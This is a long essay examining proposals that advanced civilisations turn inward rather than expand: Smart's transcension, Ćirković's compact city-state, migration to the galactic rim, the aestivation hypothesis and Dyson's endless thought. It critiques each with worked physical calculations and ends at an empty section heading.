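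Smart sees a trend towards density throughout history. Life, brains and computers arrived at shrinking intervals, as the astronomer Carl Sagan showed by fitting the history of the universe into a one-year calendar. In the comments on *The Goodness of the Universe*, his 2021 essay for Centauri Dreams, Smart adds that two thirds of Americans live on 3 percent of the country's land, and that the world's stock of digital data grows by about 55 percent a year. He also expects machines to learn at least seven million times faster than brains. To a mind that fast, a message to the nearest star and its reply would seem to take about 60 million years, so it would have good reason to keep its parts close together.

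He thinks black holes would attract such minds for several reasons. A black hole seems to offer the densest possible computer. Matter falling towards one can give off between about 6 and 42 percent of its mass-energy, compared with 0.7 percent for hydrogen fusion. A black hole's gravity also bends light, so tiny observers in orbit around one could use it as a lens to study the galaxy without sending probes.

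Gravity also slows time, so a civilisation near a black hole would see the outside universe speed up. Smart suggests that a civilisation at the black hole's edge could meet others in almost no time by its own clocks, as their black holes merged. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes produce new universes, and Smart thinks intelligence might play a part in this.

### The analogy with an embryo

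Smart argues from biology that transcension is nearly inevitable. Identical twins differ in many small ways, down to how their brain cells connect, but both grow through the same stages into adults. Chance decides most of the details, and a small set of inherited instructions fixes the outline. Smart puts the proportions at roughly 95 percent unpredictable and 5 percent predictable. If the universe works in the same way, civilisations would differ in almost every other respect, but nearly all would transcend. Those that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", as rare as serious defects in adult animals.

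Embryos develop reliably because, over billions of years, bodies that developed badly left fewer descendants, so the instructions for development improved. For the analogy to hold, the universe would also need ancestors, some way to pass on its physical laws, and selection that favoured universes whose civilisations transcend. Smart borrows Smolin's idea that universes may reproduce, but acknowledges that intelligence plays no role in Smolin's model. He calls his own account speculative.

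A reader named Alex objected that adults look reliable only because embryos with serious defects have already died. Smart replied that mature bodies also have better systems for keeping themselves stable. Both can be true, but Alex's point is a problem for the analogy, because a civilisation that failed to transcend would not die as a failed embryo does. It would remain in ordinary space, free to grow, so Smart needs another reason why such failures would be rare.

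Another reader, Brian, said Smart looked only at the dense parts of history. He argued that people built Hong Kong and Mumbai but also spread to the most remote parts of the planet, and that thinly settled places such as Greece and Britain later overtook older, denser societies. Smart agreed that societies alternate between spreading and concentrating, but replied that people who leave big cities now mostly move to well-run, walkable towns, and that even those who move farther away depend on dense digital networks.

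Neither of them addresses what happened to total resource use. Cities and computers became much denser between 1965 and 2024, yet humanity's power use roughly quadrupled. Dense places draw food, metal and energy from a much larger area. The record supports Smart's claim that activity concentrates, but gives no reason to expect a concentrated civilisation to stop needing outside resources.

### Energy, heat and mass

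Smart says that growth in inner space, unlike growth in population or consumption, has no resource limits and is constrained only by intelligence and the laws of physics. But the laws of physics tie computation to resources, because Lloyd's limit on operations per second depends on a computer's energy, not its size. Squeezing a kilogram of matter into a smaller space lets signals cross it faster but doesn't raise the number of operations it can perform each second.

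If a computer as fast as El Capitan doubled its speed every two years, it would need the energy equivalent of Earth's mass in less than 400 years, even at Lloyd's limit. Further growth would need matter from beyond Earth. Smart expects humanity to build something like a black hole within about a thousand years, so growth at that rate would use up Earth's mass before then.

Density also makes heat harder to shed. If a computer's power stays the same while its width halves, its surface area shrinks to a quarter, and it must radiate four times as much from each square metre. Its absolute temperature rises by about 41 percent. Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, the minimum energy needed for each erasure rises by the same proportion. For computers that erase information, this favours the large, cold swarms that Garrett proposes over Smart's dense computers. Reversible computers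 would avoid much of this increase.

A black hole could serve as a cold dump for the heat, but it is so small that it would absorb little radiation. One with the Sun's mass captures radiation as if it were a ball about 8 kilometres in radius. If computers at 300 K surrounded it completely, it would absorb only about 0.34 TW, less than 2 percent of the power humanity uses now. The civilisation could also drop hot matter in, but it would need a steady supply of matter.

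Slowing time is difficult too. To see the universe run a million times faster, a civilisation would have to hover about 6 millimetres above the edge of a black hole of the Sun's mass, with engines that could resist a pull more than a billion billion times as strong as Earth's gravity. A larger black hole would pull less strongly, but still far too hard for any known material to withstand. A reader named Mike asked why a civilisation that wanted to skip ahead wouldn't spread out and run its computers slowly. Smart answered that this would reverse billions of years of acceleration, though it might happen if black holes turned out to be unusable.

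In known physics, a civilisation also can't hide its mass, so it couldn't leave the universe and take its planet's gravity along. Astronomers measured the mass of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, about 4 million times the Sun's, from the orbits of nearby stars. If a civilisation compressed a planet like Earth into a black hole less than 2 centimetres across, the planet's moon would keep orbiting and its star would keep wobbling.

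Feeding a black hole for energy would make a civilisation very conspicuous, because the infalling matter glows in X-rays. Vidal (2011) accepts this in *Black Holes*. In his version of the idea, some X-ray binaries, which draw matter from a companion star as his stellivores do, might be civilisations at Type II on Kardashev's scale and Omega on Barrow's. Such civilisations would use a star's worth of power, so turning inward would not have reduced their demand for energy.

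### Why nobody would stay outside

Smart's hypothesis explains an empty sky only if almost every civilisation goes inward, because even one that stayed and spread could fill the galaxy. He gives an ethical reason why they would all refrain from spreading. Two-way conversation between stars is very slow, so a civilisation could in practice only send messages or probes one way. Smart argues that these would make the receivers more alike, and that civilisations which later met would have less to learn from one another. He thinks advanced minds would realise this and leave others alone. He also expects inward progress to be so fast that it would make any starship obsolete before it arrived.

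This reasoning applies only to contact between civilisations, since a probe mining a lifeless star system would not make civilisations more alike. Smart also does not show that all advanced minds would agree on the value of diversity. He expects ethics and empathy to grow with the complexity of a society, but acknowledges that little science now supports or refutes this. Another reader, Torque, once thought transcension explained the silence but described its mechanism as "completely unknown".

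Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a rational civilisation might turn inward and still send machines to other stars, to guard against disaster and to preserve its knowledge. He imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Each would need about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. Launching one a year would take an average of 1.4 million watts, about a twentieth of the power the El Capitan supercomputer uses. After 10,000 years, there would be one probe for each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

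His figure covers only the probe's kinetic energy, and a real launch would need more, including the energy to slow down at the other end. Even a thousand times his figure would be less than 0.01% of humanity's present energy use. A civilisation could therefore pursue dense computing at home and still send a few backups elsewhere, unless it strongly objected to sending them. Ivliev's probes would be quiet, so they could be hard to notice.

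### Looking for planets that vanish

As a test of his idea, Smart predicts that every civilisation's early radio and television signals will stop once it develops intelligence beyond biology. But signals could also stop because a civilisation died out or switched to cables and weaker transmitters, as humanity has partly done. Astronomers would have to see the signals of many civilisations stop and find out why, and they have not yet detected any civilisation beyond Earth.

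He also expects a ring in the inner part of the galaxy, where civilisations are older, to have fewer planets with signs of life than regions farther out. But exploding stars are more common towards the galaxy's centre and could produce the same pattern by sterilising planets. The test would need a way to distinguish planets whose inhabitants had left from planets where life had never lasted.

*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) attributes our failure to detect advanced civilisations to an "unconstrained transcension" that puts them beyond detection. Every empty search fits that explanation, so no search could count against it.

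Smart's most distinctive prediction, from 2021, is that within a few decades space telescopes will detect Earth-like planets "winking out" and turning into something that looks like a black hole. A planet that stopped dimming its star's light but still made the star wobble would be hard to explain in any other way. But even if every Earth-like planet winked out once in a 10-billion-year life, astronomers would have to watch more than 300 million of them to expect to see one do so in 30 years. They have so far confirmed only some thousands of planets of all kinds.

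## Ćirković's compact civilisation that optimises instead of expanding

Smart expects civilisations to turn inward because he thinks the universe develops that way. The astronomer Milan Ćirković reaches a similar picture from ordinary motives and trade-offs, without black holes or an exit from the universe. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) compares two models of an advanced civilisation. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star, draws on an ever larger volume of space and keeps adding inhabitants, so it is, or is becoming, a Type III civilisation. The "city-state" stays in its own planetary system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and tries to do everything, above all computing, as efficiently as possible. It limits its size because growing past some point would make it work less well. Ćirković calls both models oversimplified and expects real civilisations to mix them, but thinks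 most would be closer to the city-state.

Ćirković's city-state is a civilisation that has already reached Type II and can survive almost any natural disaster. To reach Type II, humanity would have to use about 19 trillion times as much power as it does now. Ćirković therefore accepts an enormous increase in energy use and disputes only that it must continue beyond the home star.

### Whether the urge to spread would fade

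Ćirković's main argument is that if the urge to spread came from natural selection, it should fade once selection stops shaping the population. Living things fill every habitat they can reach because natural selection favoured those that did. He expects advanced civilisations to become postbiological, with members that are machines or "uploads", minds copied from brains into computers. Such beings have no genes to pass on and no young to protect, and they can copy themselves using few resources. He accuses many futurists of inconsistency, because they explain human conquests by evolved instincts and then expect the same conquests from beings that would have left those instincts behind. In place of those instincts, he suggests the "Intelligence Principle" of the historian of science Steven Dick, which holds that cultural evolution is driven mainly by the effort to preserve and improve knowledge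 and intelligence.

But selection acts, with or without genes, on anything that copies itself, passes on its traits and varies in how many copies it leaves. Uploads would do all three. Suppose one upload in a million likes making copies and doubles its numbers every year, while the rest keep theirs constant. After 20 years the copiers make up half the population. They then crowd out the others unless a rule limits copying. A well-enforced rule might hold for a very long time, but the city's size would then be stable because of the rule, not because its members' wants had changed.

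Ćirković suggests that other kinds of evolution could take over, such as random drift or the inheritance of traits acquired during life. Minds that edited themselves and then copied themselves would pass on acquired traits. But those that edited themselves to want more copies would still become more common.

He used the same logic himself ten years later. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) compares two machines, one whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to make spaceships. He expects the spaceship-maker to win any realistic conflict and fill the universe with its own values. This is selection for expansion among postbiological beings, yet in the same article he repeats his claim that postbiological civilisations would leave the legacy of natural selection behind.

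Uploads might also keep their old motives because they began as human minds. A reader of the Centauri Dreams post on *Against the Empire* argued that curiosity grows from the same evolved drives as ambition, so a mind without those drives would want little. Ćirković's argument only requires uploads to lose the drive to spread, but he doesn't explain why they would lose it and keep their curiosity.

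### Delay, and a league of cities

Size has drawbacks even for a civilisation that wants to grow. Signals take longer to cross a larger computer, the links between its parts carry limited amounts of data, and noise corrupts some of that data. Ćirković concludes that expansion beyond a critical size would reduce efficiency.

This limits how large a single mind or a closely coordinated state can become, but not how many there can be. Settlers from one city could travel to another star and build a second city that computes as fast as the first. Ancient Greek cities similarly founded hundreds of settlements around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, most of which governed themselves. Corinth, for example, founded Syracuse. Ćirković quotes David Hume's view that learning does best among many neighbouring independent states, which is a reason to want more than one city.

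Communication delay also looks less serious in Ćirković's later article. He calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those that ancient empires coped with. He expects serious trouble only when messages take thousands of years or more. By that standard, delay would not prevent a civilisation from settling the dozens of stars within 15 light years of Earth, where a message and its reply would take at most 30 years in total.

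### What expansion costs, and what a city can fetch

Ćirković doubts that travel between stars will ever be cheap. He sees the history of European colonies as a warning, since Spain and Portugal seem to have lost more than they gained. He also notes that conquest costs far more than settling empty land. He thinks a society that could foresee settlers stripping one region after another, as in the economist Robin Hanson's models, would choose a different path early on.

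In 2018 Ćirković argued that plunder would be a poor reason for interstellar war, because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and billions of undefended stars would remain. If most stars are unoccupied, an expanding civilisation could settle those and avoid much of the military burden he described in 2008.

He also suggests that a city could bring distant resources home instead of settling where they are. As Wiley pointed out, moving people to resources takes less energy than moving resources to people. But hauling fuel could still yield more energy than it uses. Accelerating hydrogen to 1 percent of the speed of light takes 0.005 percent of its mass-energy, and stopping it takes as much again. Fusing it releases 0.7 percent, about 70 times the energy used for the trip if the engines waste nothing. Delivery from the nearest star would take more than 400 years. Robots could load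 the fuel, so the civilisation could expand its use of resources without colonising other star systems.

### Living on a dead star

In 1985 the astronomer Benjamin Zuckerman argued that civilisations would eventually have to migrate because their stars would die. Ćirković answers that fusion converts less than 1 percent of a star's mass into energy, while matter falling towards the star's remnant can release at least ten times as much. A civilisation able to use this energy could stay at home long after its star died. He quotes the astronomer Martin Beech, who thinks such a civilisation would explore other stars "by choice rather than by necessitated practicality".

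Ćirković's figure holds for neutron stars and black holes but not for white dwarfs, which he also lists. Matter falling onto a white dwarf releases only about 0.02 percent of its mass-energy, far less than fusion does. The Sun will become a white dwarf, so a city in the Solar System would have to make a black hole, travel to one or fuse the hydrogen that the Sun leaves unburnt.

If the city did make a black hole and turned a tenth of the Sun's mass into energy, it could match the Sun's present output for about 1.5 trillion years, roughly 150 times the Sun's lifetime. But if demand grew by 2 percent a year, 150 times as much fuel would last only ln(150)/0.02, or about 250, years longer. The black hole would therefore let a city stay at home almost indefinitely only if its demand had already stopped growing.

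### Moving to the cold edge of the galaxy

Two years before *Against the Empire*, Ćirković and Bradbury proposed in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that advanced civilisations would gather at the galaxy's rim. They assume that such civilisations care most about processing information, and a colder computer can erase more bits with each joule. Starlight, which warms anything in space, is weaker towards the rim, so computers there could run colder. Exploding stars are also rarer there, and more hydrogen is left for fuel because less of it has already passed through stars. Matter becomes scarcer farther out, which limits how far it would make sense to go.

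The paper's own figures show how much a move would gain. Near the Sun, starlight carries 7 units of energy per cubic centimetre, and the radiation left over from the early universe carries 4. (A unit is 10⁻¹³ ergs, or 10⁻²⁰ joules.) The leftover radiation alone would keep a large black object at 2.73 K. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, adding starlight of *U* units gives

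*T* = 2.73 × (1 + *U*/4)^(1/4)

Near the Sun, *U* is 7 and the bracket is 2.75. Its fourth root is 1.29, so the object settles at about 3.5 K. About 65,000 light years from the galaxy's centre, two and a half times as far out as the Sun, *U* has fallen to about 1.3. The bracket is then 1.33, its fourth root is 1.07, and the temperature is 2.9 K. Moving there from the Sun's distance allows 20 percent more bit erasures per joule. Even empty space between galaxies would allow only 29 percent more than near the Sun. At 2 percent growth a year, a 20 percent gain offsets nine years of growth.

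Ćirković and Bradbury also give a rule for the outermost regions, where efficiency rises with the square root of distance from the galactic centre. The rule holds only where starlight supplies most of the warmth. At 65,000 light years, starlight is a third as strong as the cosmic microwave background, so very little of the predicted gain remains.

Moving away from the Sun would help far more. A black ball at Earth's distance from the Sun is at about 278 K, and one a third of a light year away is at about 3.6 K, a 78-fold drop in temperature without leaving the Solar System. A working computer must also be warmer than its surroundings to get rid of its heat. At 12 K, the temperature of Garrett's film computers, a surface gives off about 140 times as much radiation as it absorbs from the sky in the Sun's part of the Galaxy, so a darker sky would hardly help.

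A civilisation willing to wait millions of years might still do more computing in the long run by moving. A journey of 39,000 light years at 1 percent of light speed takes 3.9 million years. If the travellers did no computing on the way, a 20 percent gain would make up the lost work in about 20 million years, which is short compared with the billions of years that stars last. But stars are about 50 times sparser at the destination.

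Cold computers are also hard to reconcile with the compact city, because a message would take months to cross a city running on a star's power at 3 K. For quick communication between its parts, the city would have to run warmer or use much less power.

### What an optimiser would do with a second star

The two papers treat pursuing efficiency as an alternative to expansion, and a Centauri Dreams reader asked why a civilisation wouldn't do both.

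Whether such a society would expand depends on what it wants. If it wants a fixed amount of computing, greater efficiency lowers its energy use, and it has no reason to look for another star. If it wants as much computing as possible, moving to the galaxy's edge gives it 20 percent more, while collecting the light of a second star like its own gives it 100 percent more. Ćirković and Bradbury appear to have the second kind of society in mind. They expect civilisations devoted to pleasure and those devoted to achievement to seek the greatest possible computing capacity, as well as efficiency. Dick's principle likewise holds that intelligence will be improved wherever it can be.

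Communication delays could give a civilisation a reason not to expand, since a single mind gains little from computers that take years to answer. But a society that valued knowledge for its own sake would gain from a second city even if its discoveries arrived decades late. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why the city-state would stay at home. Ćirković must also assume either that its wants are satisfied or that it cares only about its own thinking, not thinking in general.

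### Whether a city would be invisible

Ćirković intends the city-state partly as an answer to the Fermi question. He compares wasteful civilisations to cities with badly designed street lamps, which throw light into the sky and make Earth's night side visible from afar. A highly efficient civilisation, he reasons, would leak little light and so be close to invisible.

Greater efficiency can hide a civilisation's stray radio signals and light, but not its heat. A Type II civilisation that captures a star's whole output must give off the same power, however efficiently it uses the energy. Efficiency can only lower the temperature of the waste heat and shift it to longer wavelengths. Ćirković and Bradbury recommend looking for large engineering projects in the infrared, and expect such searches to do better than listening for messages.

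Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, describes a civilisation that could hide because it uses very little power. He calls it the "Introdus", a term from the novelist Greg Egan. Its members live as uploaded minds in hardware so small and efficient that its heat disappears into the natural background, and they see no need to build anything larger. He treats this as a rare exception and keeps Kardashev's scale as the best general guide, although in 2008 he had dismissed the idea of a Type III civilisation as irrelevant.

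### The empty sky and the record of empires

Astronomers have looked for Type III civilisations in other galaxies and found none. Ćirković takes this as weak support for the city-state. By one estimate he cites, the typical Earth-like planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so empires have had plenty of time to form. He finds it hard to believe that humanity is alone among some 100 billion galaxies.

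Astronomers have found no empires, which counts against the idea that empires are common. But they would see none whether the galaxy holds quiet cities or nobody at all, so the absence of empires can't distinguish between the two. Ćirković's preference for cities therefore rests on his belief that intelligent life is common, which the searches don't test.

Ćirković calls human history his weakest evidence. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the United States, against countless city-states in Greece, medieval Italy, the Maya lands and elsewhere. But small states are bound to be more numerous, since many fit into the space of one empire. The count also leaves out population. About 2,000 years ago, the Roman and Han Chinese empires together probably held more than a third of humanity, and Rome had begun as a city-state.

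### Other biospheres and tyranny

Ćirković also argues that expansion would be wrong. Settlers who made a living world habitable for themselves would probably destroy what lived there. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid a much smaller risk, that of carrying Earth microbes to Jupiter's moon Europa. A city that sent out only tiny, sterile probes would avoid the problem, but so would settlers who built their collectors around stars without living worlds. The argument is therefore a reason to choose carefully where to expand.

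Ćirković worries that expansion could lead to tyranny, because an empire needs large forces and its rulers can turn them on their own citizens. He claims only a slight advantage for the compact city on this point, and an empire may in fact be less prone to tyranny. A ruler whose orders take decades to arrive has little control over distant settlements, while the uploads in a compact city all depend on the same computers and power supply.

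By 2018 Ćirković thought that staying home also risked tyranny. The philosopher Phil Torres had argued that settling space would split humanity into warring species. Ćirković replied that people would diverge on Earth too, so preventing this would require repressive control everywhere. His own city-state has a similar problem, because someone would have to stop members who wanted to leave.

### Neighbours who contain an empire

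Many readers of Centauri Dreams objected that societies don't act as one person and that a single group of expansionists could fill the galaxy even if everyone else stayed home. Some thought prudence would drive expansion too, since one disaster can't destroy a civilisation spread over many stars. Ćirković answers the point about prudence by defining advanced civilisations as ones that can already withstand nearly every disaster. That leaves open how they became so safe, and in 2018 he himself argued that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several.

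To explain what would stop a lone expansionist, Ćirković borrows Parkinson's 2004 idea that efficient city-states would contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. They would need to notice the attempt early, and he expects them to watch the galaxy with telescopes and miniature probes. They would also need to stop it, which is hard to reconcile with his later view that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in any war between stars, since the city-states would be the attackers. The first civilisation to expand might also have no neighbours to contain it.

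In his 2009 review of the Fermi question, Ćirković acknowledged two weaknesses in the explanation. It requires many unconnected civilisations to make the same choice, and astronomers have found no trace of the large structures that such civilisations should be able to build. He thought the first problem affected the migration proposal only modestly, depending on how widely civilisations share the desire to use resources efficiently.

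Ćirković has since come to defend space settlement for humanity. In 2018 he called it the best hope for long-term survival, and warned that if humans stayed home, other species could take the resources they left and fill the universe with their own values. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he compares opponents of settlement to someone telling our early ancestors never to leave Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Much of this is compatible with a city-state, which may spread through its whole planetary system, and he still associates the worst problems with settling the galaxy. But in 2008 he wrote that expansion between the stars should not be the default assumption, and by 2018 he was urging people to think carefully before giving up expansion as the default.

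## Storing resources until the universe is colder

Moving to the galaxy's rim would let a cold computer erase about 20 percent more bits per joule. A civilisation could gain far more by waiting, because the radiation that fills space gets colder as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations are waiting now. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through hot summers. In their account, an early civilisation spreads out, takes control of a great deal of matter and then shuts down nearly everything for hundreds of billions of years, which would explain why we see no sign of it.

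### The gain from waiting

The argument starts from the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. A store of energy *E* pays for at most

*N* = *E*/(*kT* ln 2)

erasures, where *T* is the temperature of whatever finally takes up the heat. A civilisation that wants the most computation in total should therefore spend its energy when *T* is lowest. Even reversible computers have to erase some bits.

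The background radiation is now at 2.7 K. Expansion stretches its waves and cools it, and in an accelerating universe its temperature eventually halves about every 10 billion years. It doesn't fall to zero, though. An accelerating universe has an event horizon, and quantum theory predicts that the horizon gives off faint radiation of its own, as a black hole does, at a temperature of

*T* = *ħH*/(2π*k*)

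Here *H* is the rate of expansion, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second, which gives a temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Dividing today's 2.7 K by this gives the claimed gain of 10³⁰. The background takes ln(10³⁰)/*H*, or about a trillion years, to cool that far (Sandberg and colleagues say 1.4 trillion). If a civilisation could then turn Earth's mass into energy, it could erase about 100 times as many bits as it could by burning the observable universe today.

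The final temperature also gives a dormant civilisation a reason to wake up. If the universe kept cooling forever, waiting longer would always be better, and the civilisation would never use its stored resources.

The full gain is probably unattainable, because a working computer warms itself. If a civilisation of fixed size uses power *P*, its temperature is proportional to *P*^(1/4), so using the same energy 10,000 times more slowly makes it ten times colder and allows ten times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 330 million light years across, that burns all the ordinary matter inside it. The table shows three of their cases, with each gain calculated from the temperature.

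| What sets the pace | Working temperature | Gain over computing at 2.7 K | Time to use up the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon's radiation | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹³⁰ years |
| Quantum errors | 10⁻⁸ K | 270 million | about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years |
| A deadline set by the decay of matter | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 360,000 | 10³³ years |

In the coldest case, the heat from erasing a single bit takes 100 quadrillion years to radiate away. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling doesn't make stored bits more reliable, because particles tunnel through the barriers that hold them no matter how cold they are. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K the more realistic working temperature. But protons, and with them all ordinary matter, may decay long before 10⁴⁴ years have passed, so the gain could be closer to the one in the last row.

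Any of these gains would be enormous for a civilisation whose demand for computing stayed fixed. If its computing grew by 2 percent a year after it woke, even the full 10³⁰-fold gain would delay running out of resources by only about 3,450 years.

Waiting also takes patience. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation safe from disaster has little reason to value the future less than the present, and that minds which pause themselves would not experience the delay. But all the civilisation's members would have to agree to wait, or the impatient ones would start using the resources early.

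### A quiet civilisation with a large territory

Waiting multiplies the value of every kilogram by the same factor, so owning more kilograms remains just as advantageous. Claiming them is also urgent, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. In Sandberg and colleagues' scenario, the civilisation therefore expands first and sleeps afterwards. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier calculated that one solar system's resources could launch probes to nearly every other system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. By their figures, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 1,900 times the mass of a single supercluster.

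How many resources a civilisation would want to store depends on its goals. Superclusters will eventually lose contact with one another, so owning several would add little for a society that values shared knowledge, but each one would still benefit a society that wants as many happy minds as possible. A civilisation content with a limited amount of computing might never leave home, though Sandberg and colleagues warn that expanding neighbours could make that risky.

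A sleeping civilisation would also have to guard what it had claimed. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines behind to stop invaders, and to stop younger civilisations from sending out self-replicating probes. Garrett points out that these machines would have to monitor, maintain and compute in the meantime, so the civilisation couldn't be fully inactive. Even so, it could hold thousands of galaxies without colonising them, at least until it woke. It would use very little power during that time, so its energy use wouldn't indicate the size of its territory.

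It is less clear whether a sleeping civilisation would leave the sky looking natural. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its life, so letting the stars burn wastes little if the civilisation can later convert matter entirely into energy. If it can only fuse hydrogen, which releases 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, the stars are using up about a tenth of its fuel.

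In a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one commenter objected that collecting starlight now would not reduce later computation. The light is leaving anyway, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should surround its stars with collectors and use the light at once. Sandberg and colleagues regard starlight as too spread out to be useful once it has escaped, but they don't explain why no civilisation collects it at the source.

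In *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the paper, one of its three co-authors also questioned why the sleepers would be hidden, since their machines should be gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues concede part of this in the paper. Hauling matter home before cosmic expansion carried it off could multiply a supercluster's mass by as much as 2,700, but the engines would convert a large share of whole galaxies into radiation, and astronomers see nothing like that. They conclude that any sleepers near us either care only about their own region or don't mind losing contact with the rest.

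### What an erasure costs

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and economist Robin Hanson argue that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong. Bennett showed that computers need not erase information, and Hanson replied to Murphy on growth.

Erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, out of the computer. If the entropy goes into a vast body at a uniform temperature *T*, such as the background radiation, it has to go in as heat proportional to *T*, which is why the Landauer limit depends on temperature. But entropy can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. Physicists call this unused capacity "negentropy", and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature.

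Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 300 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine can run on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one and use its work to erase bits, putting the waste heat into the cold block. When both blocks reach 350 K, the engine stops. An ideal engine would by then have put

1,000 × ln(350²/(400 × 300)) = 20.6 joules per kelvin

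of entropy into the blocks, enough to erase about 2 × 10²⁴ bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't enter the calculation, so waiting a trillion years would gain nothing.

Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed a store that can supply energy but can't take up entropy, so the entropy can only go into the sky. Bennett and colleagues built a simple model of such a store and found that waiting is worthwhile in that case. But the real universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot stars beside cold planets and hydrogen that hasn't yet fused. A civilisation could erase bits now by dumping the entropy into this matter, without giving up any later benefit.

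Waiting begins to pay only when all the matter a civilisation controls has evened out and has no room left for entropy. If that matter is at temperature *T*ᵣ and the sky is at *T*, the number of bits the civilisation can still erase is proportional to

*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)

With matter at 27 K and today's sky, this comes to 6.7. At the horizon's temperature it is about 10³¹, so there is again a gain of roughly 10³⁰. Bennett and colleagues point out that the civilisation could postpone even this stage by sealing some of the background radiation in an insulated box and running an engine on the temperature difference between the box and its own warmer matter. The entropy would go into the box instead of the open sky, so the civilisation would lose nothing by doing this at once. Each box needs a little matter for its walls, so the civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls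 all the matter it can reach.

This removes the reason to stay idle today but strengthens the reason to take territory. Even cold, uniform matter that could power nothing by itself becomes worth owning, because it can be made into boxes. A civilisation that did this would also avoid releasing heat into space, where it could never be recovered, so it might be hard to see even while active. But it would have the same reason to stop stars from shining, and the stars around us shine normally. Bennett and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, that dark matter might be matter stored this way, with a few stars left burning as public art.

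Hanson adds in the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that a patient civilisation might run its computers slowly to waste less, but should start them as soon as it can. He also thinks it would need to stay fairly active to watch for attacks.

The reply depends on near-perfect insulation. Any heat that leaks into the sky early is lost for good, and Bennett and colleagues don't model the limits of insulation. They also ignore that the background thins as it cools, which makes heat harder to shed, and they aren't sure that waiting would be worthwhile even at the very end.

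Sandberg told them that their summary of his argument was fair, but this doesn't mean he accepted their criticism. He and his co-authors don't seem to have published a rebuttal. The formula for leftover heat gives such large numbers that most of the claimed gain may still lie in the far future. But if work done now doesn't reduce how much can be done later, the hypothesis no longer explains why we see no sign of other civilisations.

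### Endless thought on finite energy

The idea of sleeping through part of cosmic history goes back to Dyson (1979). Nineteen years after describing a civilisation that uses its whole star, he asked in *Time Without End* whether life could go on thinking forever with a limited supply of energy.

He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and could be rebuilt from any suitable material. He also assumed that a copy running at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. A society that kept cooling could then have ever more thoughts from the same store of energy.

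The maximum power that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the power that a mind needs falls only with the square. Below some temperature, the mind can't shed its waste heat fast enough to stay awake. Dyson proposed that it hibernate between thoughts while its radiators get rid of the accumulated heat.

Suppose the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the age of the universe. Thought then accumulates in proportion to

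∫ *t*^(−2α) d*t*

and energy use in proportion to

∫ *t*^(−3α) d*t*

Total thought is unlimited if α is at most 1/2, and the energy used is finite if α is more than 1/3, so any value in between allows endless thought on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and found that a society as complex as humanity was at the time could think forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

Such a society would grow without bound and never need a second star, but its growth would be extremely slow. At α = 3/8, the total amount of thought rises as *t*^(1/4), so it doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times as old. By comparison, a quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years.

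Dyson also wanted the society's memory to keep growing. Digital memory can't, because the society has only a fixed number of atoms to store it in. He proposed storing information in quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle between two stars, which later generations could measure ever more precisely as the universe expanded.

Dyson had assumed that the universe would go on cooling towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers reported that its expansion is accelerating, and two years later Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, used that result to argue against his idea that life could continue forever. In an accelerating universe, radiation from the cosmological horizon sets a minimum temperature, so every thought uses at least a certain amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The same minimum temperature determines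 when the sleeping civilisations in Sandberg's proposal should wake.

Krauss and Starkman argue that thought must end even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate. They calculate that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter thins out faster than mining machines can extend their reach. They also argue that hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will one day break while nobody is awake to mend it. A finite amount of matter also has only so many distinct states, so a mind must eventually either erase old memories, which gives off heat, or reshuffle the same data without having new thoughts.

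Vidal reports in *The Beginning and the End* that Dyson defended his main argument by replacing digital computers with analog ones, whose values can vary continuously. Dyson accepted that this wouldn't help if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman's limit is distant in any case, since they estimate that the energy within reach could sustain creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

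## If some groups expand while others stay

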